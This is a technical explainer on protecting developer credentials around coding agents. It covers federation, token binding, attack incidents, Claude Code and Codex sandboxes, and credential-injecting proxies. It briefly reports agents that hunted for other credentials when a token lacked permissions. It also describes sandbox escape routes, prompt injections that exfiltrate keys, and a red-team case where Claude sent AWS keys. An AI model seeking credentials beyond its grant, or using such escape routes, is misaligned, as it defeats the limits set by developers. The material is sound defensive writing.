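Claude Code's `apiKeyHelper` setting names a script to run whenever Claude Code needs a key. Anthropic suggests using it to fetch short-lived tokens from a vault, a server that stores secrets, so that the developer has no long-lived key in a settings file. But the script must authenticate to the vault, often with a login cached on the same machine, and another process running as the same user can run the script too.

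Build servers can avoid the stored secret altogether through workload identity federation. The company that runs the build server vouches for each job in a signed statement, and the job exchanges that statement for a temporary credential. Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes the exchange:

1. The platform running the job gives it a signed identity statement. GitHub's, for example, identifies the repository the job belongs to.
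2. The job sends the statement to Anthropic, along with the ID of a rule that an administrator created earlier.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the platform's public keys and compares the statement with the rule.
4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for the account named in the rule.
5. The job uses the token and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The administrator can set the token's lifetime from one minute to 24 hours. The default is one hour, though the setup wizard fills in ten minutes. Anthropic also caps the lifetime at twice the time the identity statement has left, with a minimum of one minute. By default, it accepts a statement only once if the statement has a unique ID, so a thief who finds a used one in a build log can't exchange it again.

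By default, a token obtained through federation has the same access as an API key for the same workspace. Anthropic's software looks for a key in the environment before it tries federation, so a job with a forgotten key in its settings continues to use that key instead of a federated token. Anthropic tells administrators to remove the old key from every place that supplies it, and then delete it.

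OpenAI offers the same kind of exchange for its API and Codex, according to OpenAI's *Workload identity federation*. A company that uses it no longer has to copy a developer's Codex login to a build server.

A developer's laptop usually has no platform that can confirm the identity of the programs on it. Anthropic therefore pairs federation for automated jobs with a browser login for people, according to *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. The browser login needs no API key, but it leaves a renewable credential on the machine.

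### Binding: a token that needs a key

IETF's *RFC 9449* describes DPoP ("demonstrating proof of possession"), a way to make a stolen token useless by itself. The tool creates a private key and a matching public key. When it signs in, the login server ties the access token, and optionally the refresh token, to the public key. With each request, the tool sends a short statement that names the request's address and type, signed with the private key. The service checks that the signature matches the key tied to the token.

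A thief who copies only the token can't sign the statement. But if the tool keeps its private key in a file beside the token, the thief can copy both. Binding a login to one device requires a key that can't be copied off that device, such as one held in a security chip.

Some services already require bound tokens. The social network Bluesky, for example, requires DPoP for every authorized request, according to the login software company WorkOS. Coding agents have been slower to adopt them. OpenAI documents how to move a Codex login by copying its file, which would not work if the login were bound to one machine. Anthropic tells developers to set the one-year token from `setup-token` wherever they want to sign in. GitHub's app tokens are bearer tokens too. OpenAI also lets API workloads identify themselves with a certificate during federation, but this secures the exchange and does not by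 itself bind the returned token.

### Three stolen credentials compared

Suppose a developer can write to 40 private repositories, and malware copies one GitHub credential from the laptop. The thief's script can copy a repository in 30 seconds. The refresh token in the second row lasts six months, according to GitHub's *Refreshing user access tokens*, but its access tokens last eight hours.

| What the thief copied | Repositories | Time available | What the thief can do |
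|---|---|---|---|
| One-year token for everything, stolen on day 65 | 40 | 300 days | Copy all the code in 20 minutes, come back for new code, and change any repository at a chosen moment |
| One-hour token for everything, stolen after 20 minutes, with its refresh token | 40 | 40 minutes, then up to about six months by renewing | The same, unless the thief's renewals clash with the owner's |
| One-hour token for one repository, stolen after 20 minutes, with no refresh token | 1 | 40 minutes | Copy or change that repository |

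In practice, the second credential may be nearly as dangerous as the first. The refresh token still works after the access token expires, so a thief has up to six months to use it to get a new access token. The clash in the last column happens only if the server cancels each refresh token after one use and the owner is still using the tool.

Even without its refresh token, the second credential would give a thief enough time to copy all 40 repositories, with 20 minutes to spare. Elastic found that attackers logged in with stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after infection, which suggests that many would be quick enough. A short lifetime therefore protects future code better than existing code. It also protects against thieves who come later, such as people who buy stolen logs. In the Nx attack, someone began making victims' private repositories public two days after the malware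 ran. Non-renewable one-hour tokens would have expired by then.

A token that can only read and change the code of one existing repository limits a thief to that repository, even if the thief uses it before it expires. Such a token would also have disrupted the Nx malware, which used the victim's token to create a public repository and upload the stolen data there, because it could not have created the repository.

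### UNC6426: a temporary credential with too much power

A credential can last an hour and still cost a company its cloud account. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026) describes an attack in 2025 that Google's incident responders at Mandiant investigated. An intruder whom Google calls UNC6426 went from a GitHub token stolen through Nx to full administrator rights in the victim's Amazon cloud in less than 72 hours:

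1. An employee used a code editor with the Nx Console extension, which triggered an update that ran the malware. The malware stole the employee's GitHub token and published it. Someone used it to send requests to the company's GitHub account that same day.
2. Two days after the infection, UNC6426 began exploring the account with Nordstream, a tool that extracts secrets from build systems by running malicious jobs. This exposed the credentials of a service account, which is an account for automated work.
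3. A day later, UNC6426 used the service account and Nordstream to obtain temporary Amazon credentials. The company had set up federation between GitHub and Amazon, so Amazon issued them for a role that the company's build jobs used to deploy infrastructure.
4. That role could create other roles. UNC6426 had it create one with full administrator rights.

The intruder then read files in the company's cloud storage, shut down production servers and databases, and decrypted application keys. They also renamed all the company's internal GitHub repositories and made them public. The company detected the activity three days after the infection and quickly removed the intruder's access.

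Federation verifies that a job comes from a trusted repository but can't detect whether an intruder wrote it, so UNC6426 did not have to steal an Amazon key or forge an identity statement. The role's temporary credentials would have expired, but the administrator role created with them would have lasted until someone deleted it. A short lifetime offers little protection if the credential can be used to create lasting access.

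Google Cloud recommends that deployment roles have no standing permission to create roles. A build job that only updates existing infrastructure should not have permission to create new infrastructure. Google also recommends fine-grained GitHub tokens with short lifetimes, which would have limited how far the intruder could get after the first theft. Its advice to keep tokens in an encrypted store would probably have helped less, because the Nx malware got tokens from the GitHub CLI itself.

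The Nx attack began with the same mistake, a title-checking job whose token could change the repository. GitHub's job tokens expire when the job ends, but the attacker needed the token only long enough to start the publishing job.

Agents make this kind of indirect access more likely, because companies often let them start build jobs. Goel calls build pipelines "privilege amplification" mechanisms, because an agent in a locked-down container may still be able to start a job that holds the credentials for the live system. In a small test with GPT-5.1, Goel had an agent run pipeline scripts that sent secrets out. Without a policy check, unsafe behaviour occurred in all ten runs. Restricting the agent's own token is therefore not enough if the agent can edit or start a job that has a stronger token.

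### Permissions that end with a phase of the task

Most coding agents keep the same access throughout a task, even if they need part of it for only a minute. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested PORTICO, a system that withdraws access sooner. It sits between the model and its tools and checks each request against a written contract for the task. The contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what it may never use, and which events end a temporary permission.

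In one task, the agent must add a timeout setting to a program. It starts with access to one source file and its test. When it finds that a second source file needs the same change, it requests access, and PORTICO issues a temporary permission for that file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the permission and rejects any further use of it. The model can't extend a permission by claiming it hasn't finished, because PORTICO considers only outside events, such as a test result or a person's approval.

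Santos-Grueiro used the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B to compare PORTICO with three ordinary arrangements. One set of tests tempted the agent with files and actions outside its task. Another set gave it normal coding tasks, many of which needed extra access partway through.

| Arrangement | Runs with a forbidden action, first set | Runs completed, second set |
|---|---|---|
| Full access | 100% | 97% |
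| Fixed list of allowed tools and paths | 82% | 97% |
| Coarse sandbox | 86% | 97% |
| PORTICO, starting permissions only | 0% | 21% |
| PORTICO with temporary permissions | 0% | 87% |

The same contract set PORTICO's rules and defined what counted as forbidden, so the zeros show only that PORTICO enforced the contract. They don't show whether someone could write a good contract for everyday work.

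To measure the effect of withdrawal alone, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that granted the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In one test, the agent tried to reread a file after its permission should have ended. Both versions completed all ten runs, but PORTICO blocked all ten attempts and the other version allowed them all. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write through an old permission, while the other version allowed all six.

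In a further test, after the model had finished with a permission, it received a planted instruction to use it again to change a file, alter Git's settings or contact an outside server. All six attacks succeeded when permissions were not withdrawn, and none succeeded when they were. These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never cancels permissions will accept old ones. The test checks that the mechanism works, and Santos-Grueiro does not present the results as estimates of how often real attacks would succeed.

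PORTICO sometimes kept the agent from finishing its work. On the second set, which had 37 tasks run five times each, the agent completed 161 of 185 runs with PORTICO and 180 with the fixed list. In a smaller test on real open-source projects, using several models, it completed 31 of 42 runs with PORTICO and all 42 with the version that did not withdraw permissions. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave the agent no way to get it back, and sometimes the model did not request it again. In the main test on real projects, which had 14 tasks, every arrangement finished every task with no forbidden action, so the added control made no measurable difference when the agent had no incentive to misuse its permissions.

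PORTICO controls only requests that pass through it, so it cannot stop an install script from opening a file directly. Anything the model has already read also stays in its context after the permission ends.

### Why hostile code can still use a live credential

Hostile code on the developer's machine can get around a short token lifetime by waiting for the signed-in tool to renew its token, then using the tool again. Device binding doesn't help either, because the tool signs each request with the right key on the right device. Scope still limits the hostile code, but the code can do anything the scope allows.

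In the comparison above, a thief could use the one-hour, single-repository token for 40 minutes. If the developer's setup fetches a new token every hour, though, the malware has access to that repository for as long as it stays on the laptop.

An intruder can use a short-lived token to install lasting access, as in a 2025 attack that Google Cloud describes. UNC4899, a group that Google links to North Korea with moderate confidence, tricked a developer at a cryptocurrency company into running a malicious program on a work computer. The group then reached the company's cloud, probably through sessions that were already signed in. It later obtained a service account's short-lived token and installed a backdoor in the cloud so that it would not depend on that token. It also found database passwords in environment variables, which it used to take over customer accounts and steal several million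 dollars.

Binding a secret to an application, as Chrome does with its cookies and passwords, has a similar weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fake Claude Code Page Pushes PowerShell Stealer at Devs* (2026) describes malware, spread through a fake Claude Code installation page, that inserted a small piece of code into the running browser. That code then requested the decryption key as if it were part of Chrome. The security company Ontinue analysed the malware and found that it was built within 60 days of the Chrome release that introduced the interface it used. A credential bound to a coding agent could be stolen in the same way if other programs can insert code into the agent.

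### What narrow credentials cost developers

GitHub's documentation, as of September 2026, lists the main things that classic tokens can do and fine-grained tokens can't. A developer can't use a fine-grained token to contribute to a public project without being a member, or to work in an organization's repository as an outside collaborator. A fine-grained token also can't cover several organizations, or reach GitHub's package registry or the interface that reports test results. Open-source contributors and contractors therefore still need a broader token for some ordinary work. GitHub says it is working to close these gaps.

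Narrow tokens also take more work to manage. A developer who works for three organizations needs at least three tokens, and GitHub allows 50 per person. The developer has to replace each one when it expires, though GitHub permits tokens that never expire if the organization hasn't set a limit. Goel lists similar drawbacks for companies, which need a system to issue and track the tokens and may find that narrow scopes interrupt agents' work.

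Interrupting an agent can also create a new risk, because an agent whose token lacks a permission may look for another credential that has it, as models did in Anthropic's tests with weakened sandboxes. Giving an agent a token for one repository does not limit it to that repository if it can also run the GitHub CLI command that prints the developer's own token.

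## What does a sandbox keep from the code an agent runs?

A sandbox limits which files and network hosts a process can access, so it can keep an agent with a narrow token from reaching the developer's broader tokens. The process still runs under the developer's account, but the operating system blocks some of what that account could normally do.

Claude Code and Codex can both sandbox the commands they run. In 2026, only Codex did so by default. Neither sandbox blocked commands' reads of credential files unless the developer added rules to block them.

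### How the operating system enforces the limits

On macOS, both agents start each command under a set of rules using Seatbelt, the system's built-in sandboxing framework. The kernel, the core of the operating system, handles every request to open a file or a connection and refuses any that the rules exclude.

On Linux, Codex and Claude Code both use bubblewrap, a program that gives a command its own restricted view of the disk, in which some folders may be read-only or missing. Codex combines it with seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks selected requests from a program. In Claude Code, seccomp is an optional extra that blocks Unix sockets, which connect programs on the same machine. It is worth installing because a socket can give a command access to a powerful service such as Docker, which runs containers.

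The limits also apply to every process that a sandboxed command starts. If the agent installs a package in the sandbox, the package's install script runs under the same limits.

For the network, Claude Code adds a proxy, a program that relays connections. Anthropic describes how it works:

1. Claude Code starts the command without a direct route to the network.
2. It sets environment variables that direct the command's traffic to the proxy, which runs outside the sandbox.
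3. The proxy compares the name of the requested host with the lists of allowed and denied hosts.
4. It forwards the connection, refuses it, or holds it until someone decides.

Programs that ignore those variables, including most database drivers, can't connect. Since version 2.1.284, the proxy also refuses an allowed name that resolves only to a local address. This covers the address where cloud servers provide information about themselves, often including temporary credentials.

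### Why file and network limits need each other

If a sandbox limits only file access, a script could still send out anything it can read, such as a secret in the project folder or an environment variable. If the sandbox limits only network access, a script could add a command to the developer's shell startup file, and the next terminal window would run that command outside the sandbox.

Both agents therefore protect some files even inside the project folder, where commands can otherwise write. The files Claude Code protects include its own settings, the MCP configuration, shell startup files and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs automatically. Codex keeps the `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only.

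An install script can still change the project's ordinary code. If the developer then runs the tests in a normal terminal, the changed code runs with the developer's full access. OpenAI's *Permissions*, from July 2026, warns users to treat changes to scripts and build steps as sensitive for this reason.

Agents that share a folder can also get around each other's limits. Hegelich and colleagues describe a case in which one agent reads a secret and writes it to a shared file, and another reads the file and sends it out, though each stays within its own limits.

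### What Claude Code and Codex allow by default

| | Claude Code, Oct. 2026 | Codex, June–Sept. 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On by default? | No | Yes |
| What commands can read | Almost the whole disk, including credential files | Almost the whole disk, unless a permission profile denies it |
| What they can change | The project folder, a temporary folder and folders the user adds | The project and temporary folders, or nothing in read-only mode |
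| Network | No hosts at first; Claude Code asks about new ones | Off |
| Environment variables | All, except those the user lists | All |
| If the sandbox can't work | Claude Code runs commands without it | Codex refuses commands whose limits it can't enforce |
| Native Windows | No sandbox | Sandbox, with a weaker fallback |

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* warned that sandboxed commands could read the file with Amazon cloud keys and the folder with SSH keys. The October documentation no longer gives those examples, but the default is the same. Anthropic states there is "no built-in credential deny list". Turning on the sandbox without changing other settings therefore protects these files from changes but not from copying.

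Codex's defaults are similar for reading. OpenAI's example for confining commands to the project extends the built-in workspace profile with a rule that denies reads everywhere else, so the profile alone must allow those reads. Under that profile, a command could read the Codex login file, which is plaintext by default.

Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model*, a guide for the university's Codex users, reported that in April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer however the user configured it. OpenAI's July documentation describes permission profiles, still in beta, that can deny reads of chosen paths. Duke's finding is older and may no longer hold, but a developer who relies on a rule that denies reads should test it. OpenAI provides a command for this that runs any program under the Codex sandbox and, on macOS, can log what the sandbox blocks.

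Turning off the network is the stronger part of Codex's defaults, because a script that reads a key can't send it anywhere. But package installs need the network. UT Austin warns in course slides on agent permissions that installs fail under the default setting, and the sample configuration turns the network on.

Once network access is on, Codex lets commands connect to any host unless the user also enables its network proxy. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* listed the proxy as off by default in June. According to OpenAI's September sample configuration, a profile's host rules apply only while the proxy is on, so a developer could write a list of allowed hosts that has no effect.

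The developer can instead leave the network off and approve each install. But OpenAI says permission profiles don't govern approved escalations, so an approved install script may run with fewer limits or none. In both cases, protection is weakest when an unfamiliar package runs its code.

### What runs outside the sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox covers only shell commands. Permission rules control the tools that read files, edit files and fetch web pages. Local MCP servers, hooks (commands that run at set points in a session) and helper scripts such as `apiKeyHelper` run with the developer's full access.

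If the developer blocks sandboxed commands from reading a key file, the model can still open the file with the Read tool. A prompt injection could then try to make the model send the key out with the web tool, which the sandbox's host list doesn't limit. The user's permission rules or an approval prompt might stop either step, but the sandbox would not.

A Read deny rule is better for such a file. Claude Code adds these rules to the sandbox's own list, so one entry keeps both the file tool and sandboxed commands from reading the file.

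Codex's permission profiles similarly don't cover MCP servers, connectors to other apps, or browser control, each of which has its own settings. In Forever Security's test, Codex added an attacker's MCP server to its settings, and the profiles would not have confined that server.

### Denying and masking credentials

Claude Code's `sandbox.credentials` setting lists the credential files and environment variables to protect from sandboxed commands. Each entry uses one of two modes.

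In `deny` mode, a sandboxed command can't read the listed credential files, and Claude Code removes the listed environment variables before the command starts. Anthropic's example denies the Amazon credentials file, the SSH folder and two variables holding GitHub and npm tokens. Any settings file, including the project's, can add a deny entry, but none can remove another file's entries. A separate setting, `CLAUDE_CODE_SUBPROCESS_ENV_SCRUB`, removes credentials from the environment of every process that Claude Code starts, sandboxed or not.

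In `mask` mode, the command receives a placeholder that changes with each session. When the command sends a request to an approved host, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. A script that prints the variable or writes it to a log exposes only the placeholder.

Masking needs more care than denying:

- The proxy has to decrypt the command's traffic, which requires an experimental setting. Without it, the server receives the placeholder and the login fails, but nothing leaks.
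- If the entry doesn't name the hosts for a credential, the proxy inserts the real value in requests to every allowed host.
- On Linux, a developer can mask part of a file by giving a pattern that identifies the secret. If the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code by default leaves the whole file readable.
- On macOS, Claude Code blocks the file instead of masking it, so a tool that logs in with that file stops working inside the sandbox.

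Claude Code ignores mask entries in a repository's own settings, because they authorize the proxy to send a real credential somewhere.

Either mode protects only what the developer lists. The list has to cover every tool, including any, such as Cursor, whose maker doesn't document where the login is stored.

The alternative is to block everything and then allow what a task needs. Hegelich and colleagues cite Saltzer and Schroeder, who argued in 1975 that a system should deny access unless a rule permits it. Claude Code can do this with a setting that stops sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold user files. OpenAI's workspace-only example for Codex denies access to the whole disk, then allows the project and the system files that common tools need. Blocking by default also protects credential files the developer has forgotten, though some tools may fail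 because they can't read their own settings.

### How a command can leave the sandbox

By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox if it can't start one, for example because bubblewrap is missing. With `failIfUnavailable` set to true, it exits at startup instead, which is useful for a company whose developers might not notice that the sandbox is missing.

The model can also take a command out of the sandbox. When the sandbox blocks something, Claude may retry the command with a parameter that turns the sandbox off for that command. In the October documentation, the permission mode, which sets how much Claude Code does without asking, determines who decides:

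- In Manual mode, Claude Code asks the user and labels the command as unsandboxed.
- In auto mode, a separate model reviews the command.
- In `dontAsk` mode, Claude Code refuses the retry.
- In `bypassPermissions` mode, the retry runs without a prompt.

With its default settings, the sandbox only partly replaces the approval prompts that a user skips. In `bypassPermissions` mode, the model can rerun a failed command outside the sandbox without asking, and sandboxed commands can contact any host that the user hasn't explicitly denied. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false disables the retry, and setting `strictAllowlist` to true blocks every host that isn't on the allowlist.

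If the user once allowed all commands that start with a particular program's name, that older rule also lets the agent retry them outside the sandbox.

Developers also make exceptions because some tools don't work in the sandbox. Docker is incompatible with it, and on macOS the GitHub CLI may fail to verify secure connections. One of Anthropic's suggested fixes is to add the tool to `excludedCommands`, a list of commands that run outside the sandbox. If the GitHub CLI is on that list, it runs with the developer's full access and can use its stored login.

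An attacker gains less from this exception with an install script than with a prompt injection. Claude Code compares the list with the command the model sends, so if an install script starts the GitHub CLI itself, the CLI stays in the sandbox. An agent that follows hostile instructions can run the GitHub CLI directly, outside the sandbox, though a permission prompt may still appear.

Before version 2.1.285, a repository's settings could turn the unsandboxed retry back on after a developer had disabled it in their personal settings. Companies can enforce the main settings centrally, but as of October 2026 they could not stop developers from adding their own excluded commands.

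### Containers and virtual machines

A container gives a group of programs its own files and processes. Running the whole agent in one puts its file tools, MCP servers and hooks behind the same boundary as its shell commands. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment*, from November 2026, states that the command sandbox alone isn't enough for fully unattended work. It tells users who turn off approval prompts to run Claude Code in a container, a virtual machine or its sandbox runtime.

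The sandbox runtime is a separate package that applies Seatbelt or bubblewrap to the whole Claude Code process, without a container. It is still a research preview. On Linux, it builds its list of protected files only at startup, so the list doesn't cover a repository that the agent clones later.

A container protects only the credentials that stay out of it. If a developer shares their home folder with a container, an install script inside can still read the keys stored there. Anthropic suggests checking which folders a container can change, which credentials it can reach, and which hosts it can contact.

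The agent's own login is hard to keep out of a container. OpenAI's example container for Codex stores Codex's configuration between sessions. OpenAI warns that if the user turns off Codex's sandbox inside such a container, a malicious project can steal anything in the container, including the Codex login. It recommends turning off the sandbox there only for trusted repositories.

For remote environments that run an agent's code, OpenAI provides a key that can only connect the environment. The agent's code can read this key, so OpenAI tells developers to keep their main API key and other services' credentials outside the environment.

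Codex's cloud version separates setup from the agent's work. During setup, the container has network access to install packages and any secrets the user configured. Codex removes the secrets before the agent starts, and the agent works offline by default. This protects the secrets from the agent, but a malicious package that runs code during setup could have access to both the secrets and the network.

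Containers on one computer share its kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape a container and reach the rest of the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Anthropic calls a dedicated virtual machine the strongest separation. Docker offers small virtual machines for coding agents, and Anthropic runs Claude Code's cloud sessions in virtual machines. Researchers have also found flaws in agents' sandboxes, so a developer who relies on a sandbox needs to keep it updated.

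### One install script under four arrangements

Suppose a developer on Linux asks Claude Code to install a package from npm. The machine has an Amazon key in a file, an npm token in an environment variable, and a signed-in GitHub CLI that keeps its token in a plaintext file. The package's install script tries to use all three credentials and to contact a host the developer doesn't know.

In the third arrangement, the developer has blocked access to the credential files and the npm variable, allowed connections only to npm's registry, and disabled the unsandboxed retry. The container in the last column has a firewall that allows connections only to the hosts needed for the work.

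| The script tries to | No sandbox | Sandbox on, default settings, Manual mode | Credentials denied and hosts listed | Whole agent in a container with no secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the Amazon key file | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails | Fails; the file isn't there |
| Read the npm token variable | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails; Claude Code has removed it | Fails; the variable isn't set |
| Contact the unknown host | Succeeds | Waits for the developer's decision | Fails without a prompt | Fails; the firewall blocks it |
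| Use the signed-in GitHub CLI | Succeeds | Gets the token, but needs approval to reach GitHub | Fails; the CLI can't read its token or reach GitHub | Fails; nobody has signed in |

With the default settings, the script can read all three credentials, and only the network limit keeps it from sending them to the attacker. To stop the theft, the developer has to refuse a connection request during an ordinary install, when requests for unfamiliar hosts are common. The host's name may also look harmless, as it did in the codexui-android theft.

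A malicious install script could misuse the npm token without contacting an unknown host, because the developer has to allow npm's registry for the install to work, and the same registry accepts new packages. If the token permits publishing, the script could publish malware in the developer's name, which is one way worms spread.

Masking the npm token instead of denying it would stop the script from copying the token. But if the entry lets the proxy insert the real value in requests to npm's registry, the script's own publishing request could still succeed. Public packages don't need a login to install, so a developer who uses only those can deny the token.

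In the third arrangement, the script can still read any secret that the developer forgot to list. The container avoids this as long as nobody has put secrets in it. In all four arrangements, the script can change the project's code, and a container with its own copy of the project only delays the effect until the developer merges the changes.

### Prompts, model reviewers and fixed rules

An approval prompt for an install shows the package's name but not what its script will do. The operating system checks each file and connection as the program requests it, so the sandbox's limits hold, in Anthropic's words, "even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests".

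The sandbox can also reduce the number of approval prompts. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, most sandboxed commands run without one because the sandbox limits the damage they can do. This helps if the developer would otherwise approve everything out of habit. But the install script then runs without review, so the mode makes sense only if the sandbox's limits are tight enough. With the default settings, commands that can read every credential on the disk would run without a prompt.

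Both companies also offer a model that reviews the agent's actions. Codex's automatic reviewer looks for signs of data theft, credential searches, and destructive actions, and blocks a request if the review fails or takes too long. It reviews only actions that already need approval, so it does not check a command that reads a credential file within the sandbox's limits.

Hegelich and colleagues compared different kinds of guard in a November 2026 preprint. They built ActiveSecHarness, which checks an agent's requests against fixed rules about files, network addresses and programs. They tested it on 132 attack cases and 120 harmless programming actions, all of which they created themselves.

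| Guard | Attacks blocked | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed text patterns | 44% | 0% |
| Small language model as judge | 100% | 98% |
| ActiveSecHarness's fixed rules | 94% at first, 100% after an audit | 0% |
| Fixed rules plus the model's advice | 100% | 0% |

Text patterns missed more than half the attacks, probably because an attacker can write the same command in many ways. The model blocked every attack, but only because it refused almost everything. It took a median of 142 milliseconds per decision, while the fixed rules took about 0.03 milliseconds.

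The 94% is a better estimate than the 100% of how the rules would do on new attacks, because the 100% was measured on the same cases after the audit. The last row probably reflects the audited rules too, since the model could only advise. Even the 94% comes from attacks the researchers wrote themselves. There were no refusals in 120 harmless actions, but that is still consistent with a true refusal rate of about 3%.

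The judge was Qwen3 4B, a small open model that ran locally, so its result is weak evidence about the much larger models that review commands in Codex and Claude Code. Hegelich and colleagues didn't compare their system with either agent's sandbox. Their finding that fixed rules should make the final decision and a model can add advice gives some support for combining layers.

ActiveSecHarness was also tested on 12 five-step attacks. It blocked all of them and refused no normal jobs. An idealized policy that judged each step separately missed four of the attacks, because their individual steps stayed within the task. A cruder rule that locked the agent down after it had read untrusted text refused 83% of the normal jobs. ActiveSecHarness works by marking files and sessions that contain untrusted text or secrets. Once an agent has read a secret, for example, it can't use the network until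 someone approves the access or the system removes the secret. Ordinary sandboxes apply the same limits throughout a session, whatever the agent has read.

### Approved hosts that accept uploads

A list of allowed hosts limits where a program can send data, but not what it sends. For example, many developers need GitHub for their work, and the Nx malware used it to publish stolen data. Anthropic warns that allowing a host as broad as github.com can let data leave the sandbox.

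Claude Code's proxy doesn't normally inspect encrypted traffic and relies on the host name the program gives. Anthropic acknowledges that a program could exploit this to reach a host that isn't on the list of allowed hosts. A company can replace the proxy with its own to inspect the traffic, but Claude Code's host lists then don't apply to traffic that passes through it.

An approval can also allow more than the user intends. If the user lets Claude Code's web tool fetch pages from a site without asking again, the sandbox adds that site to its allowed hosts. An install script running in the sandbox can then send data to that site.

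A narrow list therefore works best with narrow credentials, such as a GitHub token that can't create repositories. An attacker could still put their own token in the script, so the list doesn't make it safe to leave other secrets within its reach.

### Malware that starts outside the agent

An agent's sandbox limits the programs the agent starts. It doesn't cover an editor extension, a program the developer runs in another terminal, or an infostealer from a fake download page. For example, Claude Code's sandbox would not have limited the Nx Console extension, because the editor started it.

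Malware installed inside a sandbox can also run outside it later. An agent could install a package that runs malicious code on import, as TrapDoor's Python packages do, and leave it in the project. If the developer's editor or test runner later imported the package outside the sandbox, the malware would run with the developer's access.

A developer can reduce this risk by running the tests in the same container as the agent. Anthropic's sandbox runtime can also wrap other programs, such as a separate MCP server, but the developer has to start each one through the runtime.

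## Can an agent use a credential without holding it?

A sandbox that hides a credential from an agent also stops the agent from doing work that needs it. For example, if the agent can't read the developer's GitHub token, it can't push code. A credential-injecting proxy avoids this problem by running outside the agent's environment and adding the real credential to the requests it approves, so the agent can make authenticated requests without having the secret.

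The idea is older than coding agents. SSH agents work on the same principle, as does Claude Code's `mask` mode.

### How the proxy adds the secret

Suppose an agent in a container needs to read an issue in a private GitHub repository:

1. The agent's program sends the request with a placeholder where the token would go, or with no token at all.
2. The container's network rules allow connections only to the proxy, so the request has to go there.
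3. The proxy compares the destination with its rules. Some proxies also check the method, which shows whether the request reads, creates or deletes something, and the path, which shows what part of the service it concerns.
4. If the request passes, the proxy adds the real token, which it keeps outside the container.
5. The proxy forwards the request to GitHub, logs it and returns the reply.

Someone who copies everything in the container gets a placeholder that GitHub would reject. Anthropic recommends this pattern for agents that need credentials. The pattern also gives the operator one place to store secrets, one list of permitted addresses and one log. When OpenShell, a sandbox from NVIDIA, refuses a request, it logs the method, the path and the reason, so an operator can see that an agent tried to change a file through a read-only connection.

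Several hosting companies offer the same pattern. Vercel adds or replaces the part of the request that carries the credential. E2B looks up the secret's current value for every request, so a replacement key takes effect at once.

The proxy also protects credentials when the model has no reason to suspect an attack. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes an internal exercise from February 2026, in which a researcher tricked a colleague into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but included a step to send out the file with the colleague's AWS keys. Claude sent the file in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so the model had nothing unusual to detect. If the keys had been outside the agent's reach, Claude could not have sent them.

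### The problem of encrypted traffic

Most services use HTTPS, which encrypts requests between the program and the service, so an ordinary proxy can see which host the program is contacting but can't read the request or add a token to it.

Requests to the model are the easy case because Claude Code can send them unencrypted to a proxy, which adds the API key and makes the encrypted connection to Anthropic. For other services, Anthropic describes two solutions.

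The first is a proxy that decrypts the traffic. The developer installs the proxy's certificate in the agent's environment so that programs there accept the proxy in place of the real service. The proxy decrypts each request, adds the credential, re-encrypts the request and forwards it. This works with any web service and needs no new tools, but someone has to manage the certificates. Some programs also ignore proxy settings, including, by default, the function that Node.js programs commonly use for web requests. The operator can catch these programs with a network rule that redirects all outgoing traffic to the proxy.

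The second is a custom tool, often an MCP server. The agent calls the tool, and a program outside the agent's environment contacts GitHub or the database with the real credential. Nothing has to decrypt the agent's traffic, but someone has to provide a tool for each service.

A custom tool can also leave the agent fewer choices. An agent can call OpenClaw's `github_publish` tool to request that finished work be published. OpenClaw's gateway, which holds the GitHub credential, works out the repository and branch from its own records of the session, then pushes the code and opens a draft pull request. Hardy's compiler went wrong because it let its user name the file to write. An agent using `github_publish` can't choose another repository in the same way, even if it follows a stranger's instructions.

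A proxy can add a credential to a request only if the credential is part of the request. Kortix, a small company that hosts agents, separates secrets that a program sends, such as API keys, from secrets that a program uses in a calculation, such as SSH keys and the keys that sign requests to Amazon's cloud. Secrets of the second kind never leave the program that does the calculation, so a proxy has no placeholder to replace. To protect them, the proxy or tool has to do the signing itself, as an SSH agent does. Header-based proxies don't protect these keys, which is a serious gap because Amazon credentials were the largest group in Wiz's data on stolen secrets.

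### Anthropic's git proxy

Claude Code on the web runs each session in a virtual machine on Anthropic's servers, with a copy of the user's repository. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), published when the service launched, explains how a session pushes code:

1. Git, inside the virtual machine, signs in to Anthropic's proxy with a limited credential that Anthropic created for this purpose.
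2. The proxy checks the credential and what Git is trying to do. For example, it checks that a push goes only to the branch configured for the session.
3. The proxy attaches the user's GitHub token and sends the request to GitHub.

The GitHub credentials stay encrypted on Anthropic's servers and never enter the virtual machine, so an install script that searches the whole machine can't find them.

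Anthropic has since dropped the branch check. In July 2026, according to its *Configure cloud environments*, the proxy still limited pushes to the session's current working branch. By late November, Anthropic stated that the proxy "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". The proxy still blocks branch deletions and pushes of anything other than a branch, such as tags, which many projects use to mark releases.

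A hijacked session can therefore push straight to a project's main branch unless the repository prevents it. Anthropic advises users to restrict branches with GitHub's protection rules. These are in some ways a better safeguard than the proxy's check, because GitHub applies them to every push, including one made with a stolen token. But they protect only repositories whose administrators set them, whereas the proxy's check protected every repository by default.

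Neither version covers build jobs that a push sets off, which may have stronger credentials than the session does.

The proxy also limits GitHub API requests to repositories that the user attached to the session. It blocks GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main APIs, so the GitHub CLI's usual commands for issues and pull requests don't work. The proxy probably blocks GraphQL because all GraphQL requests go to a single address and name the action in the body, so a proxy can't filter them by method and path.

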